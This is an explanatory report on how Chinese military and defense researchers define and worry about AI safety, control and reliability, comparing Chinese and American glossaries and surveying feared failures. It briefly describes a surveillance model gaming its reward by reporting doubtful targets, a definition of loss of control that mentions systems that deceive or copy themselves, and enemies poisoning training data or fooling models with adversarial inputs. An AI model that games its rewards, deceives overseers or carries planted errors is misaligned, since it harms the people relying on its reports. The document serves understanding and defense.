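# How Chinese defense research frames AI safety, controllability and reliability

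## Who writes about military AI in China, and what can their publications show?

Chinese officers, military academics and defense engineers publish widely on how to keep military artificial intelligence (AI) safe, controllable and reliable. They write in a one-party state whose armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and editors and secrecy reviewers decide how much of their writing reaches the public. Foreign readers have to work out both what an author claims and how far the claim reflects anyone else's views.

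### The institutions

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the military of both the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese state. It has four services (the Ground Force, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force) and four arms, including the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force. It also publishes a large amount of academic research. COKI's *Chinese People's Liberation Army*, a page of research statistics, lists about 9,700 PLA publications across all subjects from 2000 to 2024.

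The Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA. The Party and the state formally have separate commissions, but the two work as one body, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) explains. The CMC appoints senior officers directly, and political commissars extend the Party's control down through the ranks. Lee (2023), in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, a study of Chinese defense AI, therefore concludes that the Party's priorities, and Xi's views in particular, at least nominally govern how the PLA develops and uses AI. The removal of two generals in August 2026 left the commission with two active members out of seven, and Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, still counted two filled seats in early November.

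Much of the military writing comes from three academic institutions under the CMC. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main research body on strategy and doctrine, and the National Defense University educates senior officers. Between them they have produced six editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, which *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) calls the benchmark text on Chinese military strategy. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) trains engineers and does technical research, so its researchers work more closely with actual machines. In May 2025 China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that a new engineering university for the Information Support Force would take over one of NUDT's colleges, so a college named on an older paper may now belong to a different university.

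Outside the uniformed service, state defense companies design and build most of the equipment. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, for example, makes rockets and missiles. Civilian universities with long defense ties, such as Beihang University in Beijing, do research for the military and train many of its engineers. The Chinese government calls this mixing "military-civil fusion", and Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) treats it as the working principle of the whole defense industry. The Central Military Commission has a Science and Technology Commission to promote such cooperation and to guide research, testing and evaluation, according to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the American National Defense University.

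Recorded Future (2023), a threat-intelligence company, documented that private firms, state companies, state research institutes and universities all supply services, platforms or data to help the PLA gather intelligence from public sources. Research published by a civilian university may therefore have a military customer, but the university's name alone does not prove it.

### Intelligentization

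Chinese planners describe military modernization in three stages. Mechanization gives the force modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization links them through digital networks. Intelligentization (智能化) builds AI into weapons, command and logistics. Xi endorsed intelligentization in October 2017, when he told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA would speed it up. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) uses the date of that speech as the starting point for a survey of 52 Chinese articles. It also distinguishes two terms that Chinese authors often treat as the same. "Intelligent warfare" tends to mean the use of AI in fighting, while "military intelligentization" covers all military uses of AI.

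The stages of mechanization, informatization (networking) and intelligentization overlap. China's 2019 defense white paper treated intelligentized war as still emerging, at a time when the PLA had yet to finish mechanizing and networking its forces. It warned that the gap with the world's leading militaries could widen. By late 2020, the official line had changed to developing all three together. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes parallel progress on informatization and intelligentization as a benchmark for the PLA's 2027 goals, with 2035 as the next milestone. This approach appeals to a military that sees itself as behind because it offers a chance at "overtaking on the curve", or passing a stronger rival when technology changes direction.

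It is harder to say how far the PLA has come. Lee judged in 2023 that Chinese thinking about the more radical uses of AI was still largely theoretical. In 2026, Yuan judged that China was rapidly closing the gap with the United States but had not overtaken it. Many articles on intelligent warfare describe a future force, so they are not a record of what the PLA already has.

### Learned systems, assurance and alignment

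In a conventional program, people write the rules. If an air-defense computer must ignore anything slower than a certain speed, an engineer types that speed into the code. A tester can find the line and check what the computer does just above and below the limit.

A machine-learning system gets its rule from examples. Engineers build a model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and show it thousands of labeled pictures, say of warships and ferries. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the model's answers closer to the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and working it out from millions or billions of parameters is very hard. The model may have learned to identify warships by the shape of their hulls, or equally by the grey water around most of them in these pictures. Both rules would score well in training, and the difference would show only when a warship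 appeared in blue water.

Test scores have the same weakness. If a model labels 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, its 1% error rate is a fair estimate for pictures taken under the same conditions. It is a poor guide to how the model will perform in fog, with a new camera or against decoys, and in war the enemy tries to create conditions that the test pictures didn't cover. Testers also can't try every possible picture, because even a grid of 20 by 20 black or white dots has 2^400 versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some of the Chinese authors Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed similarly write that current AI can solve problems only within a specific range and responds poorly to new situations.

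Assurance is the evidence and argument, developed over a system's whole life, that the system is fit for a stated use. The evidence may include test results, records of the training data and fault reports from the field. The argument uses that evidence to support a specific claim, for example that a drone can find vehicles in open desert by day. If the drone moves to a city, or its software changes, someone has to make the case again.

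Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned even if it perceives its surroundings accurately. For example, if developers reward a surveillance model for every target it reports, it may learn to report doubtful ones, even though its users want only correct reports. More capable systems, which plan and act over many steps, have more opportunities to go wrong in this way.

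### Ranking the sources

The table orders sources by how strongly they commit the PLA, from most to least. Sources lower in the table tend to give more technical detail, so the best source depends on the question.

| Source | Written for | Who approves it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Officials, the public, foreign governments | Party, state and military leaders | Declared policy, in general terms |
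| Military standards | Designers, factories, users of equipment | The state or military body that issues them | What equipment has to satisfy on paper |
| Procurement notices | Possible bidders | The purchasing unit | That a unit wanted something at a given date |
| PLA Daily articles | Officers and soldiers | The newspaper's military editors | Which themes the military permits or promotes |
| Academic journals | Officers and scholars | Editors and the author's institution | The range of the debate |
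| Engineering papers | Other engineers | Reviewers and the author's institution | That someone proposed or tried a method |

Official statements have the most authority, but they are few and vague. The newest defense white paper dates from 2019. The CMC issued trial guidelines on joint operations in November 2020, but Morris notes that the PLA has never released the full text. Foreign analysts therefore rely on textbooks, and the best clue to a book's authority is who wrote it. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* contrasts *Science of Military Strategy*, written by 35 researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, with *Unrestricted Warfare*, which is much quoted abroad but was written by two colonels as individuals. The textbooks are also aging. Morris considers the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* the most authoritative, and *Science of Campaigns*, the core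 text on how the PLA fights, dates from 2006, before intelligentization was policy. PLA participants in an unofficial dialogue suggested to Morris that there will be no new editions of the strategy textbook.

Military standards are good evidence of what a factory has to meet, but they don't show whether a particular system met it. The State Council and Central Military Commission's *军用标准化管理办法* (1984), a set of rules on military standardization, defined these standards as the common technical basis for defense research, production, use and maintenance. It required them to be technically advanced, safe and reliable, and economical. Drafters also had to study international and advanced foreign standards and adopt them where they suited Chinese conditions.

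Procurement notices, unlike journal articles, tie a stated need to a possible purchase. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a page from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, refers to the center's study of thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. These requests show demand, but not whether anyone delivered a working product, and public notices do not include secret purchases.

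The PLA Daily is the military's official newspaper, and Morris still rates it among the best open sources for following PLA activity and thinking. However, much of its text is political language, and word counts measure what its editors choose to print. Reports of training are also hard to trace to a unit. Exovera's *PLA Services Articles Published in June 2025* (2025) found that PLA articles generally no longer give a unit's true designation, and that none in 2025 had used the five-digit cover numbers of earlier years. Outsiders who read that a brigade tried out an AI system therefore often cannot check which brigade it was or whether the same one tried it again.

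The journals cover a wide range of subjects. Yuan's footnotes alone cite both *Command Control & Simulation*, a technical journal, and *Contemporary International Relations*, a foreign affairs journal. Peter Mattis, an American analyst whose essay Erickson posted as *Observations on PLA Studies*, warns that most published views on military tactics and techniques are "just opinions, not statements of PLA intentions". Mattis argues that an army needs a professional conversation in which officers disagree. His warning matters for foreign studies that report what PLA decisionmakers believe, such as *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). Readers of these studies need to know whether the person quoted holds a command or a teaching post.

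Engineering papers are the least authoritative of these sources but among the most substantive. Morris complains that defense industrial journals are so technical that only mathematicians or engineers can follow them. That detail is useful for questions about testing and robustness because a paper that reports a method, a dataset and an error rate gives readers something to check, although it cannot show that the method was ever used outside the laboratory.

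### What open sources leave out

Chinese law limits what any of these authors can publish. The revised State Secrets Law, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2024), defines a state secret as a matter of national security and interest that only a limited group may know for a set time. It puts all secrecy work under the Party's leadership and requires organizations to review information for secrets before they release it. *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* (Hope, 2025) quotes a December 2024 complaint from the Ministry of State Security that some units had skimped on this review. Some of what foreigners have learned from open sources may come from such lapses.

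Controls tightened again on 1 March 2025, when new rules on online military information took effect. Ten bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China and the CMC's Political Work Department. The rules ban military secrets, defense-industry secrets and any undisclosed information, and they require editors and fact-checkers to have "political literacy" as well as military knowledge. Two of the bans directly affect writing on AI safety. According to press coverage that Morris cites, the forbidden topics include weapons development and testing that the PLA has not officially disclosed, so a frank account of a failed trial is unlikely to appear online. The rules also forbid calls to separate the army from the Party, so an author may discuss which officer should approve a strike but not whether the Party should command that officer. Readers therefore cannot infer what people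 think about Party command from their silence on it.

Self-censorship is harder to measure. An engineer whose career depends on a military customer has little reason to publish that the customer's system does not work, and describing the same defect in an American system is safer. Morris sees early signs that self-censorship has increased since the 2025 rules.

Access from abroad has also shrunk. In April 2023 the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) cut off part of its content for foreign users, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). By one estimate, the database holds over 90% of the country's scholarly publications. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that the losses included theses and conference proceedings. Engineers often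 describe their methods at length in both. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* summarizes a Wall Street Journal account that American think-tank reports helped provoke the cut. CNKI later restored some material, but a notice from University of Toronto Libraries shows that readers could see only abstracts and index entries for seven series of dissertations in one CNKI product. Foreign readers never had access to classified and internal military journals, and they have now lost some of the public periodicals. *China Military Science*, one of the two leading journals of the Academy of Military Sciences, no longer appears to be open to the public, and the PLA has withdrawn its air force and navy newspapers from foreign readers.

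Someone who writes about military AI in China may never have seen a fielded system, because secrecy applies inside China too. A professor who writes on drone swarms may know American programs better than Chinese ones because the Americans publish more. Agreement among authors also does not establish official policy. Pollpeter and Kerrigan drew their 52 articles from six outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the PLA, and three-quarters of the articles came from PLA-affiliated publishers. The two analysts still cautioned that the ideas might not represent official policy. The authors disagreed so much that the analysts doubted the PLA had settled on an official understanding of intelligent warfare.

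The literature is still useful despite these limits. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China’s Intentions* recommends reading documents together with what China builds and how it behaves, since each is incomplete alone. For military AI, that means comparing articles with standards and purchases. If a journal author worries about a failure and a purchasing unit separately asks bidders to prevent it, the worry probably extends beyond the author, because different people wrote the two texts for different readers.

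## What do the Chinese terms for safety, control and trust mean?

Several of the most common words in this literature do not have the same meaning across Chinese articles, standards and purchase notices, so these sources cannot be compared reliably without checking which meaning applies. 安全 can mean safety or security, and 可控 ("controllable") has at least three meanings. Translators have to choose one, and English readers often cannot tell that a choice was made.

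### 安全: safety or security

安全 (anquan) combines the characters for "calm" and "whole", and in ordinary speech it means freedom from danger. Nyman, who studies Chinese security politics, notes that the word also covers stability and that people often associate it with crime. In law it extends to the political system. The National Security Law of 2015, quoted in Decoding China, a dictionary of Chinese political terms, defines state security partly as a relative absence of threats to the state's power to govern.

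The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, which concerns whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security, which concerns whether someone in those surroundings will harm the system. Zhao Xingyu (2026), in *Not All anquan Is the Same*, points out that the two need different evidence. Safety engineers look for faults, design limits and operator mistakes, and they report measures such as failure rates. Security engineers look for attackers and try to break into the system themselves.

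Zhao, a researcher at Wuhan University, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developer claims to have a countermeasure for every known hazard. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and changes the car's perception threshold. This security failure invalidates the developer's safety claim. If the review documents use 安全 for both safety and security, reviewers may check only whether the hazard list is complete and never ask for evidence about the update channel. The problem is more serious for weapons because enemies have a strong incentive to attack them.

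Context helps show whether 安全 means safety or security. Chinese engineers already write 功能安全 for functional safety, which concerns harm from malfunctioning electronics, and 网络安全 for cybersecurity. Zhao wants authors to use a different word, 安保 (anbao), for security in general, but accepts that existing laws and standards will keep their names.

Official texts will therefore stay ambiguous, and translators will keep disagreeing about them. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a Chinese standard, has "security" in the English title its drafters gave it, but CSET's translator rendered 安全 as "safety" in most cases. The translator of CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) preferred "security".

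Whether translators render 安全 as "safety" or "security" affects what foreigners think worries China. Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that 人工智能安全 ("AI safety") in policy documents has begun to include international concerns such as existential risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about this apparent convergence. The dangers a document lists are better evidence of what it means by 安全 than the word itself. If it discusses hackers and data leaks, it is about security, even if the translation says "safety".

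### 可控 and 自主可控: three kinds of control

可控 (kekong) combines the characters for "can" and "control". The word doesn't specify who controls what, and Chinese authors interpret it in three ways.

Chinese diplomats usually use 可控 ("controllable") to mean that a person can stop the system. In a working paper for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, China (2022) wrote that acceptable weapons are always under human control and that people can suspend them at any time. The paper's official English version translates 可控 as "manageable", which is too weak for a weapon because people can manage something without being able to stop it.

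Engineers who call a system "controllable" (可控) may mean that they can set limits on its behavior and show that it stays within them. *进攻性人工智能的道德考量与全球治理* (Wang Yingming and Shi Chao, 2025), a paper on the ethics of offensive AI, refers to the "uncontrollability" (不可控性) of machine judgment in complex situations. An off switch would only partly solve that problem, because an operator may not notice a bad judgment in time.

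Industrial planners use 自主可控 (zizhu kekong) to mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, who could cut off a technology or tamper with it. 自主, literally "self" plus "master", is easy to mistranslate because its meaning depends on what it describes. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, translates it as "autonomous" when it describes weapons, while DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) gives "indigenous" or "independent" when it describes innovation. A reader who took 自主可控 to mean "autonomous and controllable" would mistake a sentence about computer chips for one about robots. The usual translation, "indigenous and controllable", avoids that mistake but doesn't tell an English reader that the control is over suppliers.

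China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 applies the phrase 自主可控 to manufacturing and its supply chains. The thinking behind it dates back to at least 2006, when a State Council plan quoted in Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies* argued that China could not buy real core technologies in fields vital to its economy and national security. It is less clear how much of a product has to be Chinese. China Leadership Monitor describes a narrow reading of indigenous innovation, which stresses reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, and a broader one that also allows Chinese firms to adapt imported technology. Labeling a product 自主可控 therefore does not prove that every part came from China.

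A system can have any one of these kinds of control without the others. A surveillance drone with an American chip may obey every stop command even though nobody knows how its software behaves in fog. A missile built entirely from Chinese parts may fly within carefully tested limits but be impossible to recall after launch.

### 可靠 and 可信: reliable and trustworthy

可靠 (kekao) describes something people can depend on. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. If a drone has a 99% chance of completing each flight, regardless of how earlier flights went, its chance of completing 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That figure applies only under the stated conditions. It also doesn't measure safety, because a drone can reliably complete its flights and still fly to the wrong building.

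Chinese writing on AI often uses "reliable" in a broader sense than English does. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from a working group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), defines a reliable AI system as one that works consistently toward its intended goals under various conditions. The system must also withstand some malicious attacks and have a fallback for serious problems. Many engineers would call these last two properties robustness and fail-safe design, and the English word "reliable" does not convey them.

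The English edition describes the system as operating "in alignment with" its intended goals, while the Chinese edition uses 一致 ("consistent"). An AI researcher could read the English phrase as a reference to the alignment problem, which the Chinese word does not imply.

可信 (kexin) means that people can believe or trust something. The official English version of China's 2022 paper translates it as "credible", but "trustworthy" is closer, because "credible" is more natural for a witness or a threat than for a computer program. The scope of the Chinese word varies even within a single document. The Chinese edition of the Tsinghua glossary quotes the computer scientists Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and others on developing AI that is safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible, which treats trustworthiness and reliability as separate goals. (The English edition omits the quotation.) Under "trustworthy AI"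 (可信赖的人工智能), however, the working group lists reliability and controllability as parts of trustworthiness, along with transparency, explainability, traceability and predictability. Counting how often Chinese authors call for 可信 systems would therefore mix narrow requests with very broad ones.

### 失控: loss of control

失控 (shikong) literally means "lose control". AI researchers associate the standard English translation, "loss of control", with a system that has escaped its makers. The Chinese word is more ordinary and can describe a skidding car or a crisis that escalates beyond what either government wanted.

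The Chinese defense ministry's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026), a bilingual statement by the spokesman Jiang Bin, warned that unrestricted military AI could lead to 技术失控. The English text uses "technological runaway", and Jiang mentioned the film *The Terminator*, so 失控 here does point to machines escaping human control.

The two versions of Jiang's statement also differ in substance. In Chinese, he said that people must take the lead (由人主导) in military uses of AI. The English version adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Readers of the English version would therefore see a firmer commitment from the ministry than Chinese readers did.

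### One sentence and three readers

China's 2022 working paper proposes to ban autonomous weapons that have five extreme characteristics and to regulate the rest. The purpose is 以确保有关武器系统安全、可靠、可控, or "to ensure that the relevant weapon systems are safe, reliable and controllable". The official English version uses "secure, reliable, manageable". In November 2022, the state news agency Xinhua (2022) used "safe, reliable, controllable" when it reported on a position paper on AI ethics that China submitted to the same weapons convention.

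Nearly the same list appears in civilian policy. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023, called for AI to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk. The wording is so common that its use in a military text reveals little about the author's technical views. Because it lacks detail, readers would interpret it differently.

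A procurement officer writing a contract might read 安全 (safety or security) as a call for secrecy rules and protection against hacking, and 可靠 (reliable) as a maximum failure rate. The officer might associate 可控 (controllable) with 自主可控 (independent and controllable) and so require Chinese chips and software. A weapon could meet all of these requirements even if nobody could stop it after launch.

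A test engineer has to turn each term into something measurable. 安全 (safety) becomes a list of hazards with a trial for each, and 可靠 (reliability) becomes a success rate under set conditions. 可控 (controllability) becomes a set of limits, for example that a drone must never leave a marked area, plus a trial of the stop command with the radio link jammed. The sentence contains no numbers, so the engineer has to get them from a standard or a contract. A system could pass all these trials without anyone checking who made its chips.

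A diplomat reads the sentence as a position on arms control. 可控 helps separate the weapons China would regulate from those it would ban, so it allows highly autonomous weapons as long as people can still stop them. The diplomat also cares about the English translation, because "manageable" in a joint text would commit governments to less than "controllable". All three readers understand the Chinese correctly.

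### The Tsinghua and Brookings glossaries

American and Chinese experts had the same difficulty in unofficial talks on AI and national security, which Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have organized since 2019. Each team wrote its own glossary to show the other what it meant by its terms. They did not try to agree on common definitions.

Brookings (2024) published the American list on 30 August 2024, and the Chinese list carries the same date. Neither list is official. The Americans took definitions from government publications where they could. The Chinese experts drew on the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, a military encyclopedia, national standards and civilian white papers. Their group of 14 included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University.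 That makes the Chinese list better evidence of military usage than a purely civilian one would be, although it does not bind the PLA.

The teams then put forward 20 risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each team defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its list that March and one more on 20 January 2026. The last was almost certainly "loss of control", because Tsinghua CISS posted its own entry on that term the same day. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, counted 14 rounds of talks and three terminology reports from each side.

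The table paraphrases six pairs of entries. The Chinese entry on loss of control comes from Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | Tsinghua CISS | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Explains the purpose of autonomy and separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator |
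| Meaningful human control | A person gives final confirmation at key points, including just before a strike | Operators make informed decisions and know enough to act lawfully; design, testing and training ensure effective control |
| Reliability | Consistent results in varied conditions, some resistance to attack, and a fallback | Well-defined uses, with testing and assurance for those uses throughout the system's life |
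| Transparency | People can understand how the system works and decides, but without harm to national interests | People can get information about the system, from its design and data to its deployment |
| Controllability | People can direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate the system, and stay responsible for it | People can understand, regulate and manage the system's decision process and output |
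| Loss of control | The system fails to follow intended objectives, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene | People cannot direct or oversee the system, for example because it is misaligned or can deceive, improve or copy itself |

The "or" in the Chinese entry on loss of control makes it very different from the American entry, though the two look similar. If a targeting program mistakes a ferry for a warship while its operator can still switch it off, it has failed to follow its intended objective and so meets the Chinese definition. It does not meet the American one, because a person can still direct it. If one government told the other in a crisis that it had lost control of a system, the message could mean an ordinary malfunction or a machine that nobody could stop.

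Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI in Chinese literature, so Li derived one from definitions of control. Li also borrowed two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it equips or finances the group and also helps organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. Li suggests replacing the armed group with an AI system in these tests. A commander who gave a drone swarm its mission and area might then have overall control, while one who ordered each strike would have effective control.

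The Chinese and American sources also define controllability differently. Tsinghua CISS includes the power to suspend or terminate a system. Brookings puts the ability to disengage or deactivate it under a separate term, "governability". An American using the Brookings definition could therefore agree that a system is controllable without agreeing that anyone can shut it down.

In the August 2024 lists, only the Chinese experts defined predictability, task termination and task reset. Brookings names the last two in its heading for the chain of decision, but the entries under that heading cover other steps, such as acquiring and validating a target. Only the Americans gave human judgment its own entry, which quotes a Pentagon directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Chinese experts included human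 judgment in their definition of controllability, which requires it at every stage from research to use. In diplomacy over autonomous weapons, though, human judgment and human control have been rival ideas. An earlier Chinese-language report from Tsinghua CISS described the United States as favoring "human judgment" and accepting "human control" only gradually, under pressure from campaigners and developing countries.

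Both current glossaries define "meaningful human control". The Chinese experts translate it as 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control", and add that it is a scholars' concept, not an official military term. Their definition requires a person to confirm the target before a strike, while the American one requires that person to have enough information to act lawfully. A soldier who had two seconds to approve each target, with only a label on a screen to go on, could meet the Chinese definition but would fail the American one. An operator who knowingly sent a well-tested weapon into waters that held only enemy warships, and let it choose among them, could meet the American definition but would fail the Chinese one because nobody confirmed the target.

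## What failures do Chinese defense researchers fear?

Chinese defense researchers worry about problems ranging from training records kept on paper to a false alarm that starts a nuclear war. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study of Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, gives the fullest list. Newspaper articles from 2023 and 2026 show that most of these worries have persisted and that language models have added new ones.

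### The journal articles of 2020–2022

Bresnick searched CNKI for titles and abstracts that paired "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", or paired "artificial intelligence" with "weapon". Bresnick used a copy of the database from 30 March 2023, shortly before CNKI cut off foreign users' access to some of its content. After discarding irrelevant results, Bresnick read 130 articles in full and logged in detail the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or fielding military AI.

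Six of the study's seven pairs of search terms concern deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so the search was likely to find articles about escalation and unlikely to find articles about, for example, software for truck repairs. The study therefore doesn't measure how common the fear of escalation is in Chinese military writing as a whole. The published list of terms also gives the same Chinese word, 威慑 ("deterrence"), for both "deterrence" and "nuclear weapons". If the search was run that way, the "weapon" pair would still have found many of the articles about nuclear weapons, because the Chinese for "nuclear weapon" (核武器) contains the word for "weapon".

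Authors at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles. Engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. Eight articles listed no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defense links, and one from researchers attached to a ministry. The National University of Defense Technology was the most common affiliation. More than three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies.

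Few of these authors could safely write that the PLA had failed at something, so Bresnick treated their recommendations as admissions of weakness. If an author urged China to create standard datasets for testing missiles, Bresnick took this as a sign that China lacked them. Reading recommendations this way probably uncovers some disguised criticism, but it can also lead to seeing criticism where none was intended. An author may recommend better sensors simply because every military wants them. Some of the articles describe problems that all armed forces face, and Bresnick tried to separate these from problems specific to China.

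The last of the articles appeared about a month after the release of ChatGPT, so they are mainly about image recognition, drones, missiles and data networks. Most authors thought the United States was ahead. Two researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considered perhaps too harsh.

### Opaque and brittle systems

Bresnick listed 20 examples of concerns about whether current AI is trustworthy. The table counts those examples, not the articles that raised each concern.

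| Property | Examples | A typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Opaque algorithms would be risky in nuclear command or early warning |
| Predictability | 4 | Unpredictable systems will cause more accidents and mistakes |
| Reliability | 3 | Unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely |
| Controllability | 2 | People may not be able to control AI systems completely |
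| Robustness and security | 2 | Specially designed inputs can deceive a neural network |
| Bias | 1 | Image-recognition algorithms may be biased |

Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou raised explainability in a paper on missile seekers, the parts that find a target and guide the missile to it, and Han Hongtao raised it in a paper on nuclear forces. Engineers who can't tell why a seeker chose a decoy over a ship will struggle to know whether they have fixed the fault or only hidden it. Some of the researchers feared that commanders would distrust and ignore recommendations they couldn't check, while others feared automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. Both can happen in the same headquarters, because officers who can't see the reasoning behind a recommendation have no good way to judge whether it is sound.

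The authors also doubted that current systems could handle battlefield conditions. They called AI "weak", meaning it suits narrow tasks with clear limits. It handles abstract ideas badly and cannot make the value judgments needed to tell a combatant from a civilian. A neural network trained on too little data generalizes poorly, and an enemy can exploit this with adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. For instance, a pattern painted on a truck might make a drone classify the truck as a bus.

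Both examples under controllability draw on legal papers, one on crimes involving AI weapons and the other on how the laws of war should regulate such weapons. These examples describe risk in general terms, while the worries about missile seekers and training data are closer to the problems an engineer would meet at work.

The evidence is also narrower than 20 examples suggest, because a single article by Zeng Zilin supports five of them, including both on robustness. The article is about how the American military is adopting AI and what China can learn from it. It is unclear from the citation alone whether Zeng was using American defects, which are safer to write about, to make an indirect point about Chinese systems or was simply summarizing American problems.

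### Too little data from real combat

The concerns about data are more specific to China. Several authors worried that the country lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons because it has not fought a war in over four decades. Exercises can provide some data, but they are smaller and less intense than real fighting, so a system trained on them may behave differently in war. For example, if the "enemy" in an exercise drives Chinese vehicles, the model learns to find Chinese vehicles. Simulations are slow and expensive, and the authors doubted that they would resemble the next war closely enough.

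Li Boxia and colleagues pointed out in a defense electronics journal that even data from a real war would be hard to label, because combat is confused and the enemy is trying to deceive. If a missile hit a decoy and the crew reported sinking a warship, adding that record to the training set would teach the next model to mistake decoys for warships. Another author doubted that data could ever give an AI weapon the equivalent of combat experience.

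Some of the difficulties are administrative. Two Dalian Naval Academy authors writing about naval gunnery reported that units recorded some military data on paper and seldom digitized it. This introduced mistakes and prevented other parts of the military from using the data for training. Other authors complained that the PLA kept poor track of what data it had and that its services struggled to share it.

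A larger shared dataset could make a model more accurate but also easier to sabotage. Some authors warned that the more data a military holds, the harder it is to protect and the more likely an enemy is to alter it. An enemy who corrupts training data can plant an error that appears only when the model is in use. The authors also feared that an adversary might take control of a system by attacking its software, and that a military might not know whether someone had already broken into its networks.

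Communications pose a similar dilemma. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and long-range links underwater are difficult or impossible to establish. Some researchers concluded that unmanned vehicles need more autonomy to carry on without a link. That would reduce failures caused by lost links, but the vehicle would then make its own decisions just when nobody could correct it. Researchers proposed technical remedies for many of these problems, such as artificial data and methods that learn from few examples. They also complained that China lacked good ways to test intelligent weapons.

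### How a machine's mistake could become a war

In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), Bresnick re-examined more than 50 Chinese articles and found that almost every one that discussed AI and escalation predicted that AI would make escalation harder to control. Authors at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Authors affiliated with the PLA Air Force agreed.

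Different authors contribute different parts of the argument. Put together, it has five steps:

1. AI speeds up detection, planning and attack. Each side fears being slower than the other, so each delegates more decisions to machines.
2. The machines recommend or take actions for reasons that people can't inspect.
3. Some of those actions are wrong. A biased model raises a false alarm, or an autonomous weapon behaves in a way its designers didn't expect, and the other side takes the mistake for a deliberate attack.
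4. The other side responds just as quickly. Political leaders have too little time to find out what happened, explain it and call their forces back.
5. The fighting reaches systems that both sides depend on for nuclear deterrence, and one of them considers using nuclear weapons before it loses them.

The fourth step matters most, because militaries have always made mistakes but have usually had some time to correct them. A warning system that assessed 2,000 radar contacts a day and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 would raise about two false alarms a day. An officer with an hour to deal with each one could check another radar or call a ship in the area. With only 30 seconds, the officer could only believe the system or ignore it, even though the error rate would be the same.

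Cyberattacks further shorten the time to respond. Alex Lewis Richter's Jamestown survey of Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons cites analysts at the National University of Defense Technology who feared that AI-enabled attacks could paralyze nuclear systems very quickly. The victim might not know who was responsible, and the pressure to fire would be greatest in a country that planned to launch on warning, before enemy warheads landed. The US Defense Department believes China is building the sensors it would need to launch on warning. An AI model that helped interpret data from those sensors would have little relevant data to learn from, and an enemy could mislead it by choosing what to show and hide. Chinese authors also mention deepfakes, such as a fake recording of a leader that reaches the other side's intelligence service.

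Chinese authors disagree about whether AI would give leaders more or less time to decide. Writers in the *Journal of Intelligence* in 2021 expected more time, because AI would screen warning data and separate real alarms from false ones. AI could save several minutes of analysis, but faster weapons on the other side could shorten the available time by more than that. The net effect depends on the particular systems, and none of these authors offers measurements that would settle it.

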